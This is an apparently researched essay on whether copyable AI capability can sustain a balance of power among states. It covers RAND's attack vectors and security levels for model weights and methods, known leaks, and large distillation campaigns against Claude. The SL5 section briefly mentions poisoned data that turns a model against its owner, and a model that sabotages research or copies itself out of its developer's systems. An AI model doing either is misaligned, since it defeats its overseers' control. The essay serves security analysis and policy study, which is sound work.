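# Copyable AI Capability and Territorial State Power

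## What keeps a balance of power among states in place?

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate all the others together. A state that grows much stronger than its neighbours gives them a reason to arm or to ally, so a would-be conqueror tends to face a coalition. If three states have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, the strongest must consider before attacking either of the others that they would have a combined strength of 6 if they acted together. Scholars call a system with three or more leading powers multipolar. Mutual checking is the restraint that powers put on one another because each can resist or punish abuse.

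For most of history, a state's strength has been territorial power, meaning strength drawn from the population, land, industry and institutions in its own territory. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds another source of strength. Part of an AI system is a computer file and part is know-how, and a rival can copy both without invading. This raises the worry that if several powers came to rely on AI to hold each other in check, one theft or leak might undo the balance. The worry depends on a contrast with territorial power, which supposedly changes hands slowly. That assumption also needs testing, since Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and the Soviet Union broke up within months in 1991.

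### Madison's sum

James Madison's *The Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, illustrates how mutual checking might work inside a federation. Opponents of the proposed Constitution feared that the new national government would absorb the thirteen states. Madison argued that it could not, even if it raised the largest army the country could support and that army was entirely loyal to it. By the best estimates he knew, no country could keep more than one person in a hundred in a standing army, which limited the United States to 25,000 to 30,000 regulars. They would face a militia of nearly half a million citizens, or about 17 to 20 militiamen for every regular.

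The ceiling on the federal army matters at least as much as the ratio. The country's population set that ceiling, so no government could raise it through cleverness or speed. Madison added that any build-up would be slow and public. Voters would have to elect an unbroken run of traitors, the traitors would have to follow one fixed plan for years, and the states would have to look on and keep supplying the materials. He expected resistance to start long before that and to grow in steps. If a single measure was unpopular, citizens would refuse to cooperate with federal officers and their state legislature would obstruct it. Several neighbouring states acting together could make the measure too difficult to enforce. If the federal government attacked the states' authority more generally, all the states would begin corresponding and then agree on a joint plan.

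Even in Madison's account, the balance depends on organisation as well as numbers. He thought it uncertain whether the peoples of Europe could throw off their monarchs with weapons alone, but he was sure the thrones would fall if the people also had local governments of their own choosing and officers attached to those governments. His half a million militiamen count for so much because thirteen working state governments are ready to direct them. His calculation also treats a regular soldier and a militiaman as roughly equal, so a technology that multiplied the force of a small army would upset it even if no population changed.

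The check rested on territory and local institutions, and it weakened over generations, largely because the states came to depend on federal money. A commentary on David Kopel's website, *Federalist No. 46*, says Madison was right about the standing army for roughly a century and a half. On this account, formal Southern resistance to school desegregation outlasted the occasional dispatch of federal troops and ended when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education funds to segregated schools. The commentary welcomes that result but raises concern about the leverage that funding gives the federal government over the states.

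### Balancing between sovereign states

Sovereign states have no government above them. Kenneth Waltz argued that they therefore have to look after their own survival, and that balances form whether or not anybody intends them. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is probably the best-known modern statement of the balance of power. A state can balance by building up its own economy and forces, or by allying with others. Some weak states instead side with the stronger party, which scholars call bandwagoning. Stephen Walt amended the theory in 1985, arguing that states ally against whoever threatens them, and that the most powerful state is not always the most threatening.

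Waltz ranked the great powers by population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Nearly all of these lie within a state's borders. On his theory, even without AI, a balance among several great powers is less stable than a balance between two, because each power has more rivals and possible allies to misjudge.

Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that structural realism still holds when weaponry or the number of leading powers changes, and that only a change in the international system itself would require new thinking. If he was right, states with AI will keep trying to balance one another's power, but whether AI gives them a stable means of doing so is still an open question.

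### How quickly territorial power changes

A balance of power stays in place because most sources of state power are slow to build or seize. A state that wants more soldiers and workers of its own has to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. An invader has to seize land and then garrison it. Factories take years to build, as do the networks of suppliers and skilled workers around them. A tax office or an officer corps works because people have learned to obey and trust it, and a conqueror cannot transfer that obedience and trust to its own country. New technology can change the value of what a state already holds. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of the Haber-Bosch process, which made Germany less dependent on natural saltpetre for its explosives, but classes its effect on alliances and power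 as a slow burn.

France's defeat in 1940 is hard to explain by material strength. The French and British had prepared for a long war, in which they would defend for about two years before attacking. Germany attacked on 10 May and had won six weeks later. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) puts the combat power of the two sides at roughly equal, apart from Germany's larger air force, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* counts 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front against 2,439 German ones. Historians have variously blamed French doctrine, politics and society, while Shuster blames the plan. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, expected the main attack in central Belgium, so he sent his best mobile forces there and left the centre of his line, around the rugged Ardennes, thinly defended. The Germans came through the Ardennes, drove to the Channel and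 cut those forces off. Whichever explanation is right, nobody could have foreseen the defeat by counting French people, tanks and factories on 9 May.

Germany gained control of France in six weeks, but it extracted the country's wealth over four years, through a French government that it needed to keep running. After the armistice France paid Germany 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the occupiers could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* (2008). Germany also took 92 percent of France's oil, cut off 40 percent of its coal and put about a tenth of the French labour force to work for its own ends. The payments came to nearly 20 percent of French GDP in the partial first year, and to well over a third in both 1941 and 1942. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) counts them among the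 largest international transfers and finds that they contributed significantly to the German war effort. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the three economists also judged that a victor can probably extract no more than this while leaving the defeated state intact.

The Soviet Union dissolved without being conquered, about four months after a failed coup. In the mid-1980s it had 15 republics and more than 270 million people, according to the Presidential Library's *The Belavezha Accords signed*. Hardliners attempted the coup in August 1991. According to the National Security Archive (2021), its failure humiliated the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, discredited the security organs and made his rival Boris Yeltsin a hero. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the union had "ceased to exist", a date that Chapple's *End Of An Empire* treats as the end of a long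 process. The Soviet flag flew over the Kremlin for the last time on 25 December (HISTORY.com, *Collapse of the Soviet Union*, 2011).

The Soviet collapse had older causes. Teaching American History's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991* points to chronic shortages, defence spending that the economy could not sustain and an unpopular war in Afghanistan. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whose book *Collapse* the National Security Archive singles out, also stresses the economy, along with the part Russians played in destroying the union. On 26 December the people, land and factories remained, but the institutions that had made them into one power were gone, and no rival had acquired them.

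These two cases were chosen because they were fast, so they cannot show how often power shifts this quickly. They do show that territorial power does not always change slowly. A more defensible claim is that the ingredients of power change slowly, but a state can lose control of them quickly, either in battle or as the institutions that hold them together decay. Observers had years of evidence of trouble in the Soviet case but much less in the French case, where the Allied generals stayed confident until the end.

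### What there is to copy in an AI system

Most AI models that concern governments are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. During training, computers repeatedly run the network on enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in ordinary files. Together with the code to run them, they make up the trained model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, about the capacity of a common portable drive. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

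Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. Pruet and colleagues describe one from autumn 2024, a technique that let models reason longer before answering. It immediately and sharply improved performance on many difficult problems. Such insights are found in papers, in code and in what researchers know, and someone who understands one can use it without the original developer's files.

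Compute means the chips and computing time used to train or run AI models. Training takes a great deal of it. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 had taken more than ten billion times as much computing to train as the largest models of 2010. Inference, which means running a trained model, also uses compute each time. The reasoning technique made inference matter more, because a model given plenty of compute for reasoning can do tasks that it fails when given little.

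A rival can copy a model's weights and learn the insights behind it, but it has to make, buy or seize chips and then find the electricity to run them, which makes compute rather like a territorial asset. Compute is also very unevenly spread. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of large groups of AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Partly for that reason, Segal calls the AI world bipolar, and he treats a multipolar one as a hope of middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union. So a balance among several AI-armed powers is still largely a prospect.

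The files mostly belong to companies. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also notes that the firms that build new models hold most of the knowledge about what those models can do. A government may therefore not own or fully understand the AI it counts on for national strength.

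### Non-rivalry

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's. French coal was rival because France could not use any tonne that Germany burned. Model weights are non-rival because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The owner can keep running the model, perhaps without knowing about the theft.

A non-rival thing can still be secret. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography (a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key) and kept it secret for years before anyone published it. Pruet and colleagues use this case to argue that a clever enough outsider, or a good enough AI, can rediscover technological secrets without stealing anything. Secrecy delays others, and the length of the delay depends partly on how hard they are looking.

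Conquest and copying affect the balance of power differently. A conqueror gains what the loser gives up, so the gap between them changes by twice the amount taken. Someone who copies an AI model gains its capability, while the owner keeps a working model and loses only its lead. Whether that loss is disastrous depends on how much of the owner's safety came from being ahead. Copying is also harder to reverse than conquest, because an army can retake a province, but an owner who finds and deletes one stolen copy can't know whether others exist.

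### The argument in premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument that AI would make a poor foundation for mutual checking runs like this:

1. To check one another, states need strength that their rivals can neither remove nor match quickly.
2. Territorial power has this property.
3. AI capability lacks it.
4. Therefore a balance of power that rests on AI capability is fragile.

"Fragile" means that a single event, such as a theft or a leak, could leave one state able to dominate the rest.

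Whether a power can check its rivals only with strength they cannot match is partly a theoretical question. Madison's militias fit the view that it needs such strength, since the federal army could never have grown to their size. But equal strength can also restrain, as in nuclear deterrence, where rivals hold each other back with weapons that both possess. The historical evidence comes from cases in which one power caught up with another in an important technology, and from what then happened to the restraint between them. In reading these cases, a state that has lost its means of resistance should be distinguished from one whose enemy has acquired the same means.

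The evidence on territorial power is the record of conquests and collapses. France and the Soviet Union are counterexamples to the claim that it always holds. Showing that it usually holds would require frequencies across many states and decades, and an account of how much a conqueror or successor actually gets to use.

Assessing the claim about AI capability requires technical and commercial evidence on how well the leading firms guard their weights and methods, how far imitators trail behind, and how much a copied model is worth to a holder short of complements (the compute, electricity, data, skilled people and organisations that a model needs). Pruet and colleagues note that only a few countries produce frontier models, and that the groups that reached important thresholds first were the ones that spent enormous sums on computing. But they add that many other groups are not far behind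 and that algorithmic progress has been very fast.

Copying AI affects the balance of power only to the extent that states draw their strength from AI. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI output on the scale already available had not changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. That judgement is likely to date quickly. They also distinguish a world in which capability rises gradually with resources from one in which it jumps. A rival who copies last year's model gains only a modest amount if capability rises gradually, but if it jumps, a small lead might be decisive, and so might losing it. To find out how much AI contributes to a country's strength, they propose measuring how fast the country can deliver useful model output at a given quality, and how long its government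 would need to redirect its computing in an emergency. Both depend on chips and organisation, so the theft of a copy of the weights changes neither for the victim.

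## How can AI weights and methods be stolen, and how well are they guarded?

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes (22.4 trillion bits) at one byte per parameter. An internet connection of a billion bits per second, which many offices have, could transfer the whole file in about 6.2 hours.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights also reflect the data and methods the developers used, which is partly why RAND chose to study them before an AI company's other assets. The thief still needs computers to run the model, and a later section discusses how much that matters.

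The size of the file also gives its owner a way to slow theft. If the owner's hardware let only a million bits a second out of the room where the weights are kept, copying the same file would take about 259 days. That limit still allows roughly 20,000 words of English text a second, so a modest research team could probably work within it, though a service with hundreds of millions of customers could not. Much of the disagreement about protecting weights is over whether companies can operate under a limit like this.

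### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 techniques, or "attack vectors", that would help someone steal weights. It groups them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing a real user's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The techniques range from exploiting outdated software to armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets, though not necessarily against AI companies.

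The study also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but better access) |
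| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built up over decades |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart most or all of the attacks at its level, but for SL5 it need only be plausible to claim that the system would thwart most of them. The number of operations that attackers can mount also matters. The leading states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

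The experts rated each technique from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to carry it out in a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. They judged eight techniques likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. Because the ratings describe a single operation, they understate what a persistent state can do. If a state made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, it would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since one good defence might defeat all 20. But a state that would accept any company's frontier model can target the least protected company.

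The benchmarks for each level are cumulative. SL2 is mostly good commercial practice applied everywhere, with copies of the weights confined to a limited number of monitored servers. At SL3 the company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and assumes that one of them may be hostile. At SL4 it relies on hardware instead of software to enforce protections at the critical points, including a cap on the rate of output. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Spending money to block one route of theft doesn't block the others, so even excellent encryption of the main copy is of little use if a researcher has left a less secure copy elsewhere.

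The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must reduce the number of people with access to the low tens, and whether output caps do much good. Because opinions varied so widely, the upper levels are better read as organised expert judgement than as measurement. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

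Most of this analysis assumes a foreign thief who works in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. Such a government could easily obtain any frontier model that its own companies develop.

### Why methods are harder to guard than files

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the framework for weights to algorithmic insights. Drawing on 20 experts, it identified 44 attack vectors, of which 38 came from the work on weights and six were new. Most of the new ones exist because people can see and talk about ideas. For example, an outsider can coax a technique out of a researcher in conversation or read it off a screen over someone's shoulder, and an employee who leaves still knows it.

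A company can require that its weights be stored only on servers, never on laptops. This rule, part of the SL2 benchmark, prevents whole classes of attack. Companies cannot restrict methods in a comparable way, because people need them to do their work. A thief may be able to get the same training recipe from code, an internal document, a chat between colleagues or the memories of the six people who developed it.

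Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how important an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A large, complicated training pipeline might run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. But some important insights are much smaller. Their example is the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. It is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can infer some other insights from a finished product without stealing anything. For example, once a company released a model that visibly reasoned before answering, its competitors knew that the approach worked.

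A method can also be worth more than a model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months because of better algorithms. A thief who steals weights gets one model as it stood on the day of the theft, while a thief who steals a new training method can improve every model it trains from then on, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use the method. The advantage is temporary, lasting only weeks for some insights, because someone else will find the same thing or something better.

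The experts thought several of the techniques were feasible even for amateurs, because they depend mainly on defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat, including both spies and employees who say too much at a conference or party without meaning any harm.

The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete set of insights. They define five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights:

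- At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it.
- The third adds formal compartments, secrecy agreements for each compartment and monitoring for hostile insiders.
- The fourth separates compartments cryptographically, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships.
- At the fifth, people do sensitive work only in isolated facilities, possibly with living quarters on site, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most secret compartments.

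AI research often combines ideas from several areas, so restricting who can see those ideas interferes with the research itself, while restricting access to a file only inconveniences researchers. The most secure laboratory might therefore produce fewer valuable insights. The experts mostly agreed that such restrictions improve security and hinder research, but disagreed about whether the trade was worthwhile. Those with intelligence backgrounds tended to consider shielded, compartmented facilities essential for protection against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

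A company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. Anyone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, but the two assets still pose different problems for a state that wants to keep a lead. A state could in principle keep its weights in secure facilities, at considerable cost, whereas secrecy about methods mostly delays their spread, as it did with GCHQ's cryptography.

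### What SL5 would demand

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to specify SL5, the top security level for weights. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group brings together about 100 security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

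They mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. At that point, they argue, a frontier model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the company and less from serving customers. This matters because the network they propose has no connection to the outside world, so a company could not sell online access to a model kept there. RAND met the same difficulty in 2024, when it said that protecting models in public use at SL5 needed more research.

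The isolated network contains what Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave, as in the 259-day example, so the limit holds even if nobody notices an intrusion. The cap works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The company could reduce outgoing data by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before releasing its answer. Anything too big for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media.

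The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with continuous barriers on every side, no windows except where safety codes require them, and shielding against stray radio signals. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must escort anyone without it. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

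Some of this conflicts with how companies train models. If large transfers between enclaves have to go by physical media, companies might not be able to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could exchange updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance lines could ever be safe enough against a hostile state.

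AI chips are not ready for SL5 either. At that level, a chip should protect the weights even from its host computer and from physical attacks. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relies on the host's central processor, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. New hardware protections take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to press its suppliers now.

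Two further gaps may be impossible for any company to close. Private employers cannot investigate their staff as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough. Also, no one can reliably detect data that an adversary has planted to corrupt a model or turn it against its owner. A model can also be a threat on its own, by sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, but the draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

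### Where the laboratories stand

There is no public rating of the leading laboratories against these levels. The companies keep the details private, partly for good reason, since a full account of a defence would help attackers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the companies' own statements and on fairly general expert judgements.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had strengthened the protection of its weights against sophisticated non-state attackers, including through early limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. The protection it described roughly corresponds to SL3. The company did not claim to be secure against a state that specifically targeted it.

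Two outside judgements, neither of them an audit, loosely agree that basic protections are probably common. In 2024, many of RAND's interviewees believed that a lot of organisations already had many of the listed measures, especially at the lower levels. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many companies developing proprietary AI already had the first two levels of protection for their methods, or would want them. They thought a company could reach the third level without changing beyond recognition, and compared that level with what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

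It is clearer that no laboratory has reached SL5, since Thiergart and colleagues are trying to give laboratories the option of reaching it in two or three years. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement. The reasonable inference is that the leading laboratories can probably stop most criminals and casual intruders, but that none has shown it could stop a determined effort by a leading state.

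### Known thefts and leaks

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had permanently escaped its owner's control. The clear case was LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in early 2023 and that soon appeared online for anyone to download. The arguable case was a model from the French company Mistral, which confirmed in January 2024 that the model had leaked through an employee of one of its customers. In both cases, people outside the company already had copies and one of them passed a copy on, so the leak didn't require a sophisticated break-in.

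The best-known criminal case concerns know-how rather than weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with two companies in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. He had begun copying files in May 2022 using access that Google had given him, which fits the experts' emphasis on insiders.

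On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for an account of their defences and for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illicit access to the companies' weights. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, that few cases of stolen weights are known. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly reported that Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The five companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

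Khanna argued that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in an instant. Whether it could depends on what else China would need. He also told the companies that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of firms, and he has a point about where the risk lies. Khanna, a senior member of the relevant committee, had to ask for the information by letter, which suggests that little of it had reached Congress.

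### How little the absence of known thefts proves

The short list of known cases offers little reassurance, because thefts by the attackers who matter most to a balance of power probably do not usually come to light. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is consistent with research on the software flaws that attackers use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, citing earlier RAND work, report that when an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, it takes 6.9 years on average for somebody else to make it public.

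How much the absence of reported thefts should reassure an analyst depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks that only one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 28 percent. If nine in ten would have become public, it should fall to about 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the experts' testimony suggests that state espionage is closer to the first case.

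Someone who posts a frontier model's weights online wants people to download them, so a public leak would become known almost at once. The record therefore shows that open leaks of closely held frontier models have been rare, but it shows very little about quiet theft by a state that wants to keep the weights for itself.

Theft is difficult to detect even when it runs up a bill, which copying a file of weights does not do. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Such a key lets its holder use a model through the developer's computers without obtaining the weights. The thieves ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR did not notice immediately because its usage was normally high and the key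 had no spending limit.

A theft might be discovered later if a rival company suddenly sold a model that behaved just like a competitor's, because researchers would compare the two and investigators would look into it. A government could avoid that scrutiny by running the stolen model only on its own computers, for intelligence work or weapons research. Even complete and honest answers to the letters sent to the five companies could not rule out a theft, because they would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

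## How fast does AI capability spread without theft?

A state can gain a rival's AI capability without stealing it. It can buy access to the rival's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. It can download a comparable model whose developer has published the weights. Its researchers can also work out the same methods themselves. In 2026, the best freely downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones on one broad measure, and further behind on some tasks that governments care about.

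Each route gives the newcomer something different. Distillation provides examples of a model's behavior but not its weights, so the imitator still has to train its own model. Open release provides the weights, usually without the training data or the know-how to build a successor. Researchers who rediscover a method understand it and can build on it, but they have to supply everything else themselves.

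### How distillation works

To distil a model, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They write many prompts, record the teacher's answers and adjust the student's weights until it gives similar ones. They can also use the teacher to create practice problems or grade the student's attempts. Outputs that show step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn from them how to reach an answer.

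Companies routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils its larger Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash. The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service. They need only the access that any business customer buys, so guarding the weights does not stop them.

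According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, often by generating training data, but the developer still has to do the rest. A developer therefore cannot get a whole model through distillation alone, and needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from.

### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories bought access from resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed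 the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The prompts focused on coding, using software tools, and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision. DeepSeek's staff also asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produced step-by-step training examples in bulk. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

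Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, corroboration by other companies. It has not published the records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution.

In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much higher figure for Alibaba over a partly overlapping period, along with figures for four other companies.

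| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of the alleged methods used prompts written by people outside the laboratories. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that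 such purchases are particularly hard to prevent because the original users may have been legitimate.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic distillation since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

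The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million because that figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations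 of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused the United States of using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests.

The ministry has some grounds to complain of a double standard. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American laboratory Thinking Machines generated early training data with models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the allegation of thousands of fake accounts.

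### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The American accounts differ on how much the Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. The three agencies say distillation is central to the companies' strategy, and Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one. She told the Senate committee that public information does not show how much it contributes, and that Chinese scientists are innovative.

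Anthropic has a commercial interest in its answer. It competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China, which would look less effective if Chinese laboratories had caught up through their own ingenuity. These interests are a reason to want evidence from someone else, though they don't make Anthropic wrong.

The exchange counts measure the companies' effort but are weak evidence of how much they gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the 16 million exchanges reported in February would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. Alibaba's 151 million would total about 3 percent. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when they teach a model to reason and follow instructions, so a few billion tokens of good examples could matter a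 lot. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it published no figures with the claim.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two versions. Only the Chinese laboratories could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public, could help outsiders judge how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against either model. If Chinese models match them after the usual few months, direct distillation cannot be the reason, although training on weaker versions of Claude may have helped. If Chinese models stall below that level, they will appear to have depended on distilling stronger models. Tighter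 defences could provide similar evidence. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which should make its transcripts less useful for training other models. If Chinese progress slowed after such a change, that would also suggest dependence on distillation, provided that access to chips did not change at the same time.

### The lag of open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without stealing anything, and the company cannot recall the copies. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so capability distilled from a closed model can then be released to everyone. If the American agencies are right about Moonshot, some of the capability of closed American models became available to every government when Moonshot published Kimi K3.

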